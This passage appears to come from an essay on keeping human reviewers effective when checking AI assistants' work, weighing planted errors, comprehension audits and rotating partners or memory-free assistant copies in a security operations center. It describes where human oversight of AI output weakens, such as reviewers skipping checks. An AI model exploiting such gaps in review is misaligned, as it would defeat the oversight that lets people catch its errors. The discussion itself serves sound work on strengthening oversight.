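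There is less evidence that planted errors make people check better. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in their first three solutions, saw how those solutions had performed, and then fixed 18 of 35 in the next three. Every participant received this feedback, so the gain could have come from practice. The benefit of seeing an agent fail also seemed to fade after one correct task, which suggests that a yearly test would do little.

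Frequent planted errors can lead reviewers to spend more time checking than they save. Suppose reviewers use the figures in *Counting the Bandages* to decide whether to check, and 1,000 drafts contain 40 real errors. Adding 10 planted errors raises the error rate to about 5%. If reviewers lose as much for missing a planted error as for missing a real one, a full check becomes worthwhile for them. They would then catch all 40 real errors and save 400 hours, but spend about 455 hours checking. Planting errors makes sense only if a missed real error loses the organisation more than the 10 hours given in the reviewers' instructions.

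*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people understand the AI's work, because it argues that approval without understanding is meaningless. In a security operations center, a colleague could ask the analyst who closed a ticket to explain the evidence without opening the assistant's summary. This might reveal a loss of knowledge before it causes an error, whereas a planted error shows only whether the analyst caught that mistake.

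Rotating partners is the least tested idea. A different analyst would not share the pair's shorthand or its assumptions about which alerts to ignore. In Brennan's experiments, people were less likely to reuse old terms with a new partner. A SOC could also rotate the assistant by putting the same question to a copy without stored memories. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 94.8% of the moral questions correctly with no earlier context and 55.7% with Mem0's memories. But a copy without memories would also lack the backup schedule, so when the two copies disagree, the analyst would still have to check which is right.
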